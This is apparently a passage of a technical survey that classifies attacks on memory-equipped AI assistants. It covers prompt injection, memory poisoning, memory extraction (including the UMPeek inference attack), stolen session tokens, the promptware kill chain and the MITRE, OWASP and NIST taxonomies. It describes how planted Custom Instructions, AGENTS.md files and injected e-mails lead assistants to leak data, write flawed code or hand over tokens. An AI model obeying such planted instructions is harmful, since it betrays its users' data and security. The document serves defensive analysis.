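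Hostile text can also get the assistant to choose which information to send to the attacker. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a search advertisement that displayed a genuine Claude address but sent anyone who clicked on it to a link carrying injected instructions. The instructions could ask Claude to summarise earlier conversations into a profile of the user, or to find chats about a particular subject, such as a coming merger. This helps an attacker who can extract only a small amount of data, because a summary of Maya's largest client is much shorter than everything she has written about it. Oasis Security sells security products and describes what was possible rather than how often it worked.

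All these attacks require the assistant to do something its user wouldn't want, which a better-trained model might refuse to do. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack without this requirement. The attacker is a collaborator or service provider the assistant is supposed to deal with. They send only ordinary requests, never ask about the assistant's memory and see only its replies and visible actions.

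The attack works because an assistant uses what it remembers to decide how to act. Suppose a supplier asks Maya's assistant to suggest a restaurant for a meeting, and it proposes only vegetarian ones. He hadn't mentioned food, so his request doesn't explain the suggestions. They may reflect something stored about Maya, but they could also be due to chance or the model's general tendencies. He asks for another restaurant and gets another vegetarian one. Then he asks the assistant to choose the catering for a training day. Another vegetarian choice would support his guess that the assistant has stored a dietary preference for Maya, while steak would contradict it.

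The researchers automated this reasoning in a method called UMPeek. It looks for choices the request left open, proposes explanations, and picks the next request to distinguish between the remaining ones. It keeps a claim about the user only if the claim is based on a visible choice and nothing contradicts it. The claim must also hold up in a second request unless the assistant has made the connection explicit.

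They scored the results with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision, the share of the attacker's claims that are right, with recall, the share of the stored facts that the attacker finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

UMPeek scored 0.619 in simulated tasks across four benchmarks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests. The best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100. Several of the earlier attacks try to recover stored text or hidden prompts, which the assistant never displays in this setting.

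The choice of requests mattered more than their number. In a smaller comparison, UMPeek scored 0.651 and a version with a fixed list of requests scored 0.281, although both used about 15 follow-ups. The text of the first reply alone gave a score of 0.003. Someone inspecting Maya's outgoing messages one at a time could therefore miss the leak, which appears only when the recipient compares several answers.

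Li and colleagues also tested memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented users and no more than three requests each. UMPeek scored 0.500 on average, and the best alternative scored 0.180. The tests used only 20 facts per service, and UMPeek's margin of error on Google's service overlapped with those of other methods. The researchers had first confirmed that each service had retained the facts, so the scores apply only to facts an assistant has kept.

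The attacker infers a statement such as "the user is vegetarian" but doesn't obtain the sentence in Maya's memory. That stretches the definition of memory extraction, which concerns stored records, but the privacy loss is much the same if the statement is correct. The attacker can learn about fewer things this way, though, because a correspondent can infer only what affects the choices he is able to ask for. A client's tax figures, for example, don't influence the choice of a restaurant. If Maya let the assistant negotiate her fees, a prospective client might work out the lowest fee she had told it to accept.

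Separating users' memories does not help against this attack, because the assistant is using Maya's memory on her behalf. Making the model resist every injected instruction does not help either. The only complete protection is for the assistant to stop acting on what it remembers when it deals with outsiders, which makes it less useful to Maya.

### How the effort compares with a token thief's

The thief who holds Maya's session token doesn't need to guess at subjects, avoid overlap or spell out names, and can ask the assistant for a list of memories instead of browsing. The thief could paste in the request that Anthropic published for people moving to Claude from another assistant, which Willison (2026) reproduces. It asks the old assistant to list every memory it has stored about the user in a form that is easy to copy.

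Researchers have measured only how much attackers without the user's access can extract. Thirty requests to a shared memory extracted at most a quarter of the records, and twenty uses of a hostile tool extracted just under half. Given how accounts work, it is reasonable to expect that an attacker with the user's access can read everything the user can, but none of these studies has compared how many records attackers obtain with a stolen token and with a hostile tool on the same assistant.

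Such a test might find a smaller gap than the contrast suggests. Anthropic's request ends by asking the assistant whether the list is complete, which suggests that even a cooperative assistant may leave something out. A thief who copies the memory files from a device avoids that problem, but only some assistants store them there. Outsiders can also sometimes extract a large share. In the SPORE experiments, frequent use of the tool yielded 90.5 per cent of the store when the agent retrieved six records at a time instead of three.

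The comparison also leaves out what each attacker needs to gain access and how long that access lasts. The thief needs malware on Maya's laptop or a token bought from someone who had malware there, while the tool's maker needs her to install the tool and keep using it. Maya can end the thief's access by revoking the session, perhaps within a day. A tool she trusts may stay connected for a year and receive notes written after the thief lost access.

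## Attacks that combine classes, and how to sort them

Many attacks belong to more than one class. A thief with Maya's session token can plant a memory as well as read her notes, and a file that misleads an AI agent can let a stranger get her login. Three questions help to sort such cases, though they are a working tool and not part of any published standard.

- Access: whose access does the attacker use?
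- Instructions: would the attack still work if the model never followed instructions from untrusted content?
- State: does the attack read what is stored, change it, or both?

If the attacker uses the victim's own login, device or storage, a compromise came first. If the attack would fail against a model that ignored strangers' instructions, it depends on prompt injection. Reading stored data is a different harm from changing it, and changing long-term memory is memory poisoning.

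Maya's first two thefts are easy to sort. The token thief used her access, didn't need to mislead the model and only read. The sender of the hostile e-mail had no access to her account, needed the model to follow the instructions, and got it to read two tax returns and send them out. These six cases are harder:

| Case | Whose access | Still works if the model ignores untrusted instructions? | Stored state | Classes |
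|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief logs in to a victim's account and plants preferences | The victim's | Yes | Changed | Compromise, then memory poisoning |
| A thief uses a stolen API key to insert text into a chat | The victim's | Yes | Changed | Compromise, then prompt injection |
| A website drops an instruction file that a coding agent later obeys | The attacker's own website | Depends on what counts as untrusted | Changed, possibly also read | Indirect prompt injection, possibly then compromise |
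| SPORE, in which a hostile tool extracts memories | The attacker's own tool | No | Read, and in one version changed | Prompt injection and memory extraction, sometimes with memory poisoning |
| A stranger's document contains a false fact and no instruction | None beyond sharing a document | Yes | Changed | Memory poisoning |
| Another user queries a shared memory | The attacker's own account | Yes | Read or changed | Memory extraction or memory poisoning |

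The answer to the instructions question is "yes" in four rows that have little else in common, so someone who relied on that question alone would group all four with the token thief. The answer does show whether a model that resisted injection perfectly would have stopped the attack.

### Stolen access used to write

*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who buys or steals a programmer's ChatGPT login to plant instructions rather than to take data. The attacker uses Custom Instructions, a setting whose text ChatGPT adds to every prompt, to tell ChatGPT to write code with a particular security flaw. When the programmer later requests a program in the usual way and puts the flawed code into use, the attacker gains a way into any system that runs it.

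As of June 2025, anyone who could log in to an account could change this setting. ChatGPT did not alert the owner, even if the change came from a computer on another continent. It showed the text only on a settings page.

The researchers tried to make GPT-4o write code with 13 kinds of flaw and succeeded with all of them, though the attack contributed less to some than to others. For three kinds, GPT-4o wrote flawed code in response to harmless requests, with nothing planted. When a planted request asked for code open to SQL injection, GPT-4o used the safe method instead. The researchers got that flaw only by giving it a faulty safety check to copy.

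Eight people then did two programming tasks on accounts with planted instructions, and seven submitted code containing both flaws. Most of the study's participants were graduate students with security training. But every participant faced either this attack or a second one, so the study can't show how many people would have missed similar flaws in ordinary AI-written code.

This attack is a compromise followed by memory poisoning. The planted text counts as long-term memory because ChatGPT keeps it between sessions and puts it in the context window. The thief reads nothing, so the attack is not post-compromise data extraction, although the access question alone would suggest it. Changing the password does not remove the planted text.

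A thief can also write into a single conversation. MITRE's *Thread*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers who use stolen API keys to insert text into any of the victim's chats, and classifies this as direct prompt injection. Kupchik did much the same with the tokens he took from desktop apps, making Microsoft 365 Copilot output the opposite of what its user asked for. The app loads a chat's messages only once, so the user would not have seen the inserted text without reloading.

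This worked less well on ChatGPT and Claude, where the user's next message replaced the inserted one. Kupchik planted a memory instead and then restored the user's original message. The memory stayed, and the chat looked almost as it had before.

In all these cases, the model receives the thief's words as the user's own, so it would obey them even if it ignored every instruction in e-mails and web pages. The answer to the instructions question is therefore "yes", as it would be if nobody had manipulated the model, even though the user didn't give these instructions and wouldn't want them followed. The answer to the access question explains the discrepancy, because the thief is writing in the place reserved for the user.

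Kupchik reported his findings to Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of them treated the attack as a vulnerability in its product. Microsoft reasoned that the attacker was already running as the same user in the same logon session, so the attack crossed no security boundary. That is a fair answer to whether the app has a flaw, but it doesn't help a victim who has removed the malware and still has a false memory in her account.

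### Files that a coding agent obeys

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes an attack that doesn't require anyone's login. The company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for a file with that name in the folder where they start and treat its contents as standing instructions from the owner.

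A web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose the file's name. Operating systems won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but a text file gets no such check. According to Forever Security, the planted file makes the agent rewrite its own configuration, and the agent can then install malware or hand over its login token.

The malicious file was real, and the agent did try to follow it. Forever Security's explanation is that a website put the file there, but nobody at the customer knew where it had come from. The researchers then showed that this route works by running the attacker's own file against Codex on an isolated machine and reproducing the attack on Claude Code.

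Forever Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. Elsewhere it says only that half of the companies it measured had employees using such agents, which is a much weaker claim.

Whether this attack relies on untrusted instructions depends on whether trust is judged by a file's location or its origin. The agent is built to obey AGENTS.md, so the file's location makes it trusted, and Forever Security therefore says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. But a stranger wrote the text, and an agent with that information should have ignored it. Origin is the better test for sorting attacks because it is based on who wrote the instruction, and it classifies this attack as indirect prompt injection.

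The instructions question is much more useful for telling this attack from one that looks almost the same. Google Cloud describes a folder that is presented as a coding challenge and contains a malicious settings file. When someone opens the folder in a code editor, the editor reads the file, which can lead to hidden code being downloaded and run. This is ordinary malware because no model has to follow instructions for it to work, even though the folder was laid out for an AI coding tool.

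### False facts, shared memories and hostile tools

Dash and colleagues call memory poisoning fundamentally different from prompt injection because a planted fact, like the building firm's false account number, needs no instruction.

We can sort this attack with the state question. It became memory poisoning when the assistant stored the false account number. If the assistant had only repeated the number to Maya that morning and saved nothing, the attack would have been ordinary invoice fraud.

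The forged web request that adds a memory is hard to classify using the access question because it carries Maya's login cookie. But the attacker never holds the cookie, so her account is not compromised.

MEXTRA and MINJA both attack a shared memory, but MEXTRA extracts other users' records and MINJA plants a hostile one. Both attackers use their own accounts, and neither needs a hostile web page or document. The access and instructions questions therefore have the same answers for both attacks, and only the state question distinguishes them.

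MINJA's developers reported that more than 95 per cent of their attempts planted a record and that, on most datasets, more than 70 per cent had the intended effect. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that the developers tested the attack largely under idealised conditions.

If a model ignored the instructions from SPORE's hostile tool, the systematic extraction would stop, but some data might still leak. Gao and colleagues point out that an assistant booking a medical appointment may send health details from memory to the booking service even when no one is attacking it.

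Some attacks on people who use assistants belong to none of the classes. In the second attack that Ryu and colleagues tested, a malicious browser extension leaves ChatGPT's answer unchanged on the screen, but when the victim copies code from it, the extension puts a version with two flaws on the clipboard. Ten of 13 participants submitted code with both flaws. The attacker has compromised the browser but has not misled ChatGPT or changed anything it stores.

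### The promptware kill chain

Attacks can also be sorted by the order in which their steps happen. In security, a kill chain lists the stages of an attack, from getting in to doing damage. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for promptware, meaning prompts designed to behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model. The paper applies it to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column shows how many cases the paper's case table marks for each stage.

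| Stage | What the attacker does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets hostile text into the context window (prompt injection) | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Gets the model past its safety training or its operator's rules (jailbreaking) | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Has the model find out which files, tools and data it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | Leaves hostile text where the model will meet it again | 17 |
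| Command and control | Has the model keep fetching new instructions | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Steals data, moves money, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

Brodt and colleagues use "initial access" more narrowly than others in this field use "prompt injection." Initial access is complete once the hostile text is in the context window, whether or not the model follows it. In Maya's case, it was complete once the assistant read the e-mail.

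Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access can be enough when the model would normally do what the text asks, as with Maya's tax returns, but they still mark privilege escalation in nearly every case. Their privilege escalation entry for EchoLeak refers only to Copilot automatically combining retrieved material, which isn't jailbreaking in the usual sense.

Conventional attackers do their reconnaissance before breaking in, but in this chain it comes afterwards because the attacker uses the injected text to make the model gather information. An attacker who already knows how Gemini or Copilot works can skip this stage. Only one case included it, a demonstration from August 2024.

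Persistence takes two main forms. In the retrieval-dependent form, the hostile text stays in a mailbox or document and returns whenever the assistant retrieves it. Nine of the 17 cases work this way. None of them requires changing the assistant's memory, so this form of persistence doesn't imply memory poisoning.

In the six retrieval-independent cases, the text gets into something the application loads automatically, such as ChatGPT's saved memories. Assistants that search their memory often miss the hostile record when the new task is unrelated to it, so for them Brodt and colleagues go too far in saying that this form guarantees the text comes back.

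Command and control lets the attacker change the instructions later. It requires persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet. In a demonstration from October 2024, a memory planted in ChatGPT contained an instruction to keep checking a page on the code-hosting site GitHub for new instructions. In the other case, from January 2026, a Copilot session kept fetching prompts from the attacker's server.

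Malware can also use an AI service only as a channel for command and control. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes malware that collected encrypted commands from OpenAI's service, carried them out on the infected machine and posted the results back as messages. The malware never ran a model, so it isn't promptware.

An attack can move laterally by getting one agent to trigger another on the same device or by spreading to other people. Morris II, an e-mail worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, got assistants to copy the hostile text into their outgoing messages, where other people's assistants would read it. Data theft was the most common final action in the 36 cases.

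The paper gives three different counts of attacks with four or more stages. The count is at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, but the case table lists 22, of which 13 have four stages and nine have five. The paper's summary by period also adds up to 22. It includes 15 attacks from 2025 and January 2026, which may be where the introduction's figure came from.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Five stages |
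|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Brodt and colleagues see a steady rise, but most of it comes from comparing later periods with 2023, which has only three cases. Between the two later periods, the share of cases with four or more stages rose from 58 to 71 per cent, but the share with five hardly changed.

The total also depends on counting retrieval-dependent persistence, such as a hostile e-mail left in a mailbox, as a separate stage. Excluding it would leave 17 cases with four or more stages.

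Most of the cases are demonstrations, and a few people produced many of them. Security researcher Johann Rehberger produced 12 of the 36 cases. Nassi, one of the paper's authors, co-wrote the studies behind three of the nine five-stage cases. The table is good evidence that long attacks are possible against products people use, but a trend in it may partly reflect what these researchers chose to try next.

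None of the 36 cases starts with a stolen login, because promptware by definition begins with a prompt. The token thief who reads Maya's chats reaches the last stage of the chain without going through the first. But prompt injection can lead to a conventional compromise. In two cases, injected text led an agent to install ordinary malware, which then received commands in the usual way. Brodt and colleagues note that running code on a machine can begin a separate kill chain.

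### Recording a mixed attack step by step

A class label describes how an attacker gets a result, and a stage describes what the result is for, so the same label can appear at different stages. The attacker who planted instructions in ChatGPT used memory poisoning for persistence. For the companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons, the favourable memory was itself the objective. An intruder who has Copilot search for passwords is extracting data as reconnaissance for the next break-in.

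*SoK* (2026), which classifies prompt injection techniques, makes a similar distinction. It matches the promptware kill chain's jailbreaking methods to its own techniques. It excludes persistence, command and control, and lateral movement from the classification as parts of an attack's life cycle, and it treats data theft as a goal.

A record of a mixed attack should list each step separately. MITRE's record of Kupchik's attack has 13 steps, including separate ones for stealing the token, inserting text into a chat, inserting text into memory, reading the victim's chats and deleting them.

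Suppose Maya uses a coding agent to rename invoices in her Downloads folder, where a website has left an instruction file. The first four steps below follow Forever Security's account, and the last two are what a thief could do next.

| Step | Class label | Kill-chain stage | What is left to clean up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website saves the file | None yet | Initial access | The file |
| The agent reads the file and follows it | Indirect prompt injection | Initial access is complete | The agent's session |
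| The agent rewrites its configuration | None of the three, because settings aren't memory | Persistence | The changed settings |
| The agent sends its login token to the attacker | Exfiltration, which makes a compromise possible | Action on objective | The token |
| The attacker logs in as Maya and reads her chats | Post-compromise data extraction | Outside the chain, which starts from a prompt | Nothing can recall the copies, so she has to warn her clients |
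| The attacker saves a false bank account for a client | Memory poisoning | Outside the chain, though it serves as persistence | The false memory |

If the incident report listed only "prompt injection", Maya might delete the file and think she was finished. The attacker would still have a working token, and the next refund to that client would go to the wrong account.

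## How the main published taxonomies classify these attacks

A security team investigating Maya's thefts will probably want to record them under labels other teams use. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to do at each step. OWASP, an open community best known for its lists of web security risks, sorts them by the risk to the application. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts them mainly by the attacker's objective and capabilities.

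Three hypothetical attacks on a user named Maya illustrate how the schemes differ. A thief uses a stolen token to read her chat history, an e-mail makes her assistant send out a file, and a web page gets the assistant to save a false preference.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue that includes Kupchik's attack on desktop apps, has two levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one step, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. The tactics resemble the stages of the promptware kill chain, but an attack in ATLAS can begin with a stolen login.

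These techniques are the most relevant to an assistant like Maya's. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document store and adds what it finds to the context window. The full codes begin with "AML."

| Technique | What the attacker does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | Gets a model to follow hostile instructions, typed in directly or placed in content it reads | Prompt injection |
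| T0080.000, Memory | Gets the assistant to save instructions or preferences that affect later sessions | Memory poisoning |
| T0080.001, Thread | Puts instructions in a chat, where they affect the rest of that chat | Prompt injection |
| T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes the agent's system prompt, data sources, tool settings or security controls | None of the three |
| T0082, RAG Credential Harvesting | Uses a model to find passwords and keys in internal documents | Depends on whose access the attacker uses |
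| T0083, Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Takes keys and tokens from an agent's settings | Usually post-compromise data extraction |
| T0084, Discover AI Agent Configuration | Finds out which tools and data an agent can reach, and what triggers it | Depends on whose access the attacker uses |
| T0085, Data from AI Services | Gets an AI service to retrieve data from documents or connected tools | Depends on whose access the attacker uses |
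| T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sends data out in the parameters of a tool call | Exfiltration |
| T0091.001, Web Session Cookie | Opens an AI application as the victim with a stolen cookie | Compromise |
| T0092, Manipulate User LLM Chat History | Edits or deletes chats to hide what happened | A later step in a compromise |

T0081 labels steps that the three classes don't cover, such as when Maya's coding agent rewrote its settings. Such a change outlasts the agent that made it and affects every other agent that uses the same settings.

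T0082, T0084 and T0085 have no fixed class because they don't specify how the attacker got in. T0085 applies when a thief uses Maya's token to ask the assistant for clients' bank details, and it can also apply when a hostile e-mail gets the assistant to look up the same details. Someone who reads only that code can't tell whether to revoke a session or look for a hostile e-mail.

Copilot can show an intruder only what the hijacked account could already open, but this limit may not apply to other agents. According to MITRE's description of T0085, an organisation may give an agent access to tools and data that its users can't reach directly. For example, if an employer connects an agent to the payroll system with the agent's own login, an intruder could ask it for salaries that the hijacked account has no permission to see.

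T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning, covers both memory and threads. If an incident report gives only this parent code, Maya can't tell whether she needs to delete a saved memory or just abandon a chat. MITRE notes that a thread can span several sessions, and that in a shared Slack channel one person's message can affect how the agent later treats everyone else.

Prompt injection is the only route into memory that the entry describes. A web page that tells Maya's assistant to remember a preference fits that description well. A false note that a thief types into her memory settings, or that a forged web request adds, fits the entry's title but not its explanation.

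ATLAS also has separate codes for some of the ways hostile content can arrive. T0099 covers false information or instructions planted in a data source that an agent's tools consult. MITRE advises readers to also consider T0093 if the content came in through a publicly accessible channel, such as e-mail. T0078 may apply instead if the content came directly from the attacker's website, and T0110.002 applies if a hostile tool altered its own reply. These distinctions nearly record the attacker's position, which most of the techniques in the table omit.

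T0078, Drive-by Compromise, includes web pages whose injected text changes what the model does. "Compromise" has its wider meaning here, because the page's owner may never control Maya's account or device.

### The stolen-cookie entry

MITRE added most of these techniques recently. It added T0080 to T0086 on 30 September 2025. Four weeks later, it added T0092, along with techniques for taking credentials from a running program and using stolen tokens, and a new tactic called Lateral Movement. These later additions cover much of what Kupchik did with the desktop apps. MITRE added the stolen-cookie entry, T0091.001, on 30 June 2026.

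This entry is the closest match for the token thief. It lists chat histories first among the things a thief might reach with a stolen cookie. MITRE's only platform label for it is "Predictive AI", which covers systems that classify or forecast. That must be a mistake, given the text, and a team that filters the catalogue for generative AI or agents would miss the entry. Its link to an entry on stealing cookies also wrongly goes to T0103, which is about attackers deploying their own AI agents.

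MITRE rates the maturity of each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised. Among the techniques from T0080 onwards in the table, only T0086 is rated as realised, the highest rating. The stolen-cookie entry is rated as demonstrated, but this is poor evidence that the attack is rare, because MITRE last changed the entry two months before Anthropic began locking out users whose sessions criminals had hijacked.

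### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP ranks risks and keeps only ten on each list, so a common attack can be left out. Its list for agents came out in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents the list as a response to real incidents and names an example for most entries. Three of the ten are most relevant to Maya.

ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, covers the hostile e-mail, with EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, as the example. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant in which someone asks Copilot to summarise an e-mail thread, and a message in the thread redirects it to collect earlier e-mails and attachments and send them out.

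ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, is mainly about agents, although its name suggests that it covers the token thief. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant's powerful GitHub token leaks to a second agent that should have fewer permissions, and an attacker gets that agent to make a private code repository public. The attacker uses the second agent as a confused deputy, whereas the token thief can use the token directly.

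ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers the false preference. OWASP's example is an attack on Gemini's long-term memory. Sotiropoulos says the attack still affected Gemini's answers weeks later. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a co-lead of the work on this entry, says the central question is what happens when an agent processes untrusted input and also carries it forward.

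That question would separate ASI06 from ASI01 quite cleanly, but Sotiropoulos includes false content in the context window, as well as in long-term memory, in ASI06. A hostile e-mail that misleads the assistant for one morning could therefore belong to either entry. The name of ASI06 was also unsettled for a time, and it appears as "Memory & Context Injection" in one of his slides, marked as a release candidate.

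Other entries overlap too. ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, covers an agent that misuses a legitimate tool because of a manipulated prompt, as Maya's assistant did when it forwarded the tax returns. Her false refund fits both ASI06, which covers how the false account number got into memory, and ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, which covers why nobody stopped the payment. In Sotiropoulos's similar example for ASI09, a Copilot calls a supplier payment safe because of a poisoned memory, and a finance employee then approves the fraudulent payment.

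### OWASP's list for language models

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list for language-model applications in August. According to SC Media, the order is:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

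For this edition, OWASP (2026) compared a vote of its members with data on thousands of real incidents. The security company Invicti writes that the vote and the incident data fully agreed only on sensitive information disclosure, but Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says they agreed most clearly on excessive agency. The ranking helps a company decide what to work on first, but it is little help in classifying a given attack.

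The hostile e-mail is prompt injection (LLM01), and because client data left the account, it also led to sensitive information disclosure (LLM02). LLM02 describes what the victim lost, so it also applies to MEXTRA, the attack in which one user of an agent extracts other users' records. Filing incidents under LLM02 alone could therefore put an outsider's e-mail and a customer's own queries in the same category.

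The false preference is harder to place. According to Respan, which sells software for running AI applications, OWASP's list for language models applies while the model is a component of an application, and its list for agents applies once the model has tools and carries memory from one session to the next. By that rule, a poisoned memory belongs on the list for agents. But Invicti reports that OWASP has widened LLM01 to include memory persistence, which puts a poisoned memory on both lists. Respan adds that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two and that OWASP advises people to read both.

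Data and model poisoning (LLM05) might narrowly cover a poisoned memory. Sotiropoulos defines the 2025 version of that entry as tampering with the data used for training, fine-tuning or embeddings. The note about the building firm was not in any of the model's training data, but Maya's assistant does turn its records into embeddings so that it can find them. Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09), which includes harmful content in a document store, might also cover the note.

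Hidden context exposure (LLM08) was called system prompt leakage in 2025, and Invicti says it now covers any hidden operational context. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes hidden context as material that shapes the model's behaviour and that end users should never see. Its examples are the system prompt, developer instructions, retrieved company policy and tool descriptions.

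Under that definition, Maya's memories probably don't count as hidden context, since she can read a summary of them. Another user's record in a shared memory fits better, because it affects the answer and the person asking should never see it. MEXTRA could therefore go under LLM08 as well as LLM02. Neither Invicti nor SecureFlag mentions user memory, so other readers might interpret the definition differently.

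### NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive from generative AI. They then group attacks on generative AI by four objectives: disrupting the system (availability), making it produce wrong or unintended results (integrity), obtaining restricted information (privacy), and getting around limits on how people may use it (misuse).

The taxonomies also classify attacks by what the attacker can control or reach. An attacker with query access can type prompts into the system. One with resource control can change documents or web pages that the model will read, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. Others can tamper with the training data or the model itself. These capabilities correspond closely to the attacker position in a threat model.

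The hostile e-mail and the false preference both require resource control, so both count as indirect prompt injection. They differ in objective, because the e-mail violates privacy and the preference violates integrity. The taxonomy's closest match to memory poisoning is knowledge-base poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the integrity attacks that use indirect injection.

The token thief's objective clearly falls under privacy, but none of the capabilities describes the thief's position. The thief has query access, but so does anyone with an account, and this attack depends on the account being Maya's. A thief who only reads old chats doesn't query the model at all. This is a reasonable limit for a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, since stealing a login cookie works the same way whether or not the website runs a language model.

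The edition came out in March 2025, before OWASP published its list for agents and before MITRE added its entries on poisoned memories and stolen cookies.

### Three events in four schemes

The table gives the closest label for each event. OWASP lists EchoLeak as an example of ASI01 and the attack on Gemini's memory as an example of ASI06. The other placements are based on how each scheme describes its entries.

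| Scheme | A token thief reads chat history | An e-mail makes the assistant leak a file | A web page plants a false preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | T0091.001 for a stolen cookie; T0085 as well if the thief questions the assistant | T0093 (delivery), T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection), T0086 (sending the file) | T0078 (delivery), T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection), T0080.000 (saving the preference) |
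| OWASP, agents | No good match; ASI03 is the nearest | ASI01, possibly with ASI02 | ASI06 |
| OWASP, language models | LLM02 at most, and only by its result | LLM01, with LLM02 as the result | LLM01 |
| NIST | Privacy objective, but no matching capability | Indirect prompt injection, privacy | Indirect prompt injection, integrity |

ATLAS separates the three events most clearly. The second and third share only the code for indirect injection. But most events require several ATLAS codes, so if two analysts each pick just one, the first might label an e-mail T0051.001 and the second might label the same e-mail T0086, without realising they had seen the same attack.

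OWASP's list for agents gives prompt injection and memory poisoning one main label each, which makes it the most convenient scheme for telling them apart. It is much less useful for classifying post-compromise data extraction.

OWASP's list for language models puts both the malicious e-mail and the false preference planted in memory under LLM01 (prompt injection). An analyst who sorts by what the victim lost would instead put the e-mail under LLM02 (sensitive information disclosure), which may also cover the attack that uses a stolen token.

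NIST's taxonomy has a similar problem when an analyst uses only half of it. Sorting by capability groups the e-mail with the false preference, and sorting by objective groups it with the token thief. Using both separates all three attacks, but the analyst has to know what the attacker wanted. Suppose Maya finds a planted record of a preference for copying invoices to an unfamiliar address. The attacker may have wanted her clients' data or to collect payment on forged copies of the invoices. T0080.000 and ASI06 apply in both cases because the record is the same.

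The four schemes are not fully independent. Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, was also on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list for agents. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) also links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS. These links can save a company a lot of work when it has to report under several frameworks, but they don't help with a threat that is missing from both the lists and the frameworks.

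### No single entry for post-compromise extraction

None of the four schemes has one entry for reading an assistant's data with access gained in an earlier compromise. MITRE uses "post-compromise" in its definition of the Discovery tactic, but there it means exploring a system after breaking in.

The stolen-cookie technique comes closest to such an entry. It describes a thief who logs in as the victim and may then read chats and private data. But it also covers a thief who changes the agent's settings and reads nothing, and it covers only cookies. Tokens like those Kupchik took from desktop apps come under a neighbouring entry, T0091.000. The entry identifies the credential a thief used, so someone still has to record separately what the thief read.

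OWASP's omission is easier to explain. Its lists cover failures in applications built on language models, and the application is working correctly when it shows Maya's chats to someone who presents her valid token.

Stolen files fit even less well. In Hudson Rock's OpenClaw case, T0083 would cover the gateway token and the private key, both of which the owner can replace, but not the memory files that the malware also took.

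## Which defences work against which class

A defence works by removing something an attack needs. In post-compromise data extraction, the thief needs a login that still works to read the user's chats. Prompt injection, such as through a hostile e-mail, requires a model that follows a stranger's instructions and a tool to carry them out. Memory poisoning requires an assistant that saves a false note and later relies on it.

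### Training the model and filtering what it reads

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) sorts defences against indirect injection by where they act. Some train the model, some filter or rearrange what it reads, and others use ordinary software outside the model to limit it.

Training makes the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard attack on agents with no other defence. It succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of task, but against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 per cent. Some of that gap may be because the attack's wording has been public since 2024 and developers could have trained against it.

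A persistent attacker does better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups with an automated attacker that adjusted its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret they held, the first two within ten rounds. Someone who e-mails Maya normally gets no feedback with which to make such adjustments.

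Filters try to keep the hostile text from reaching the model at all. Ma and colleagues tested them with a second model, which rewrote each attack up to six times and learned only how often each version had worked. These are the results on GPT-4o-mini for three filters and for DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions:

| Defence | Standard attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
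| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
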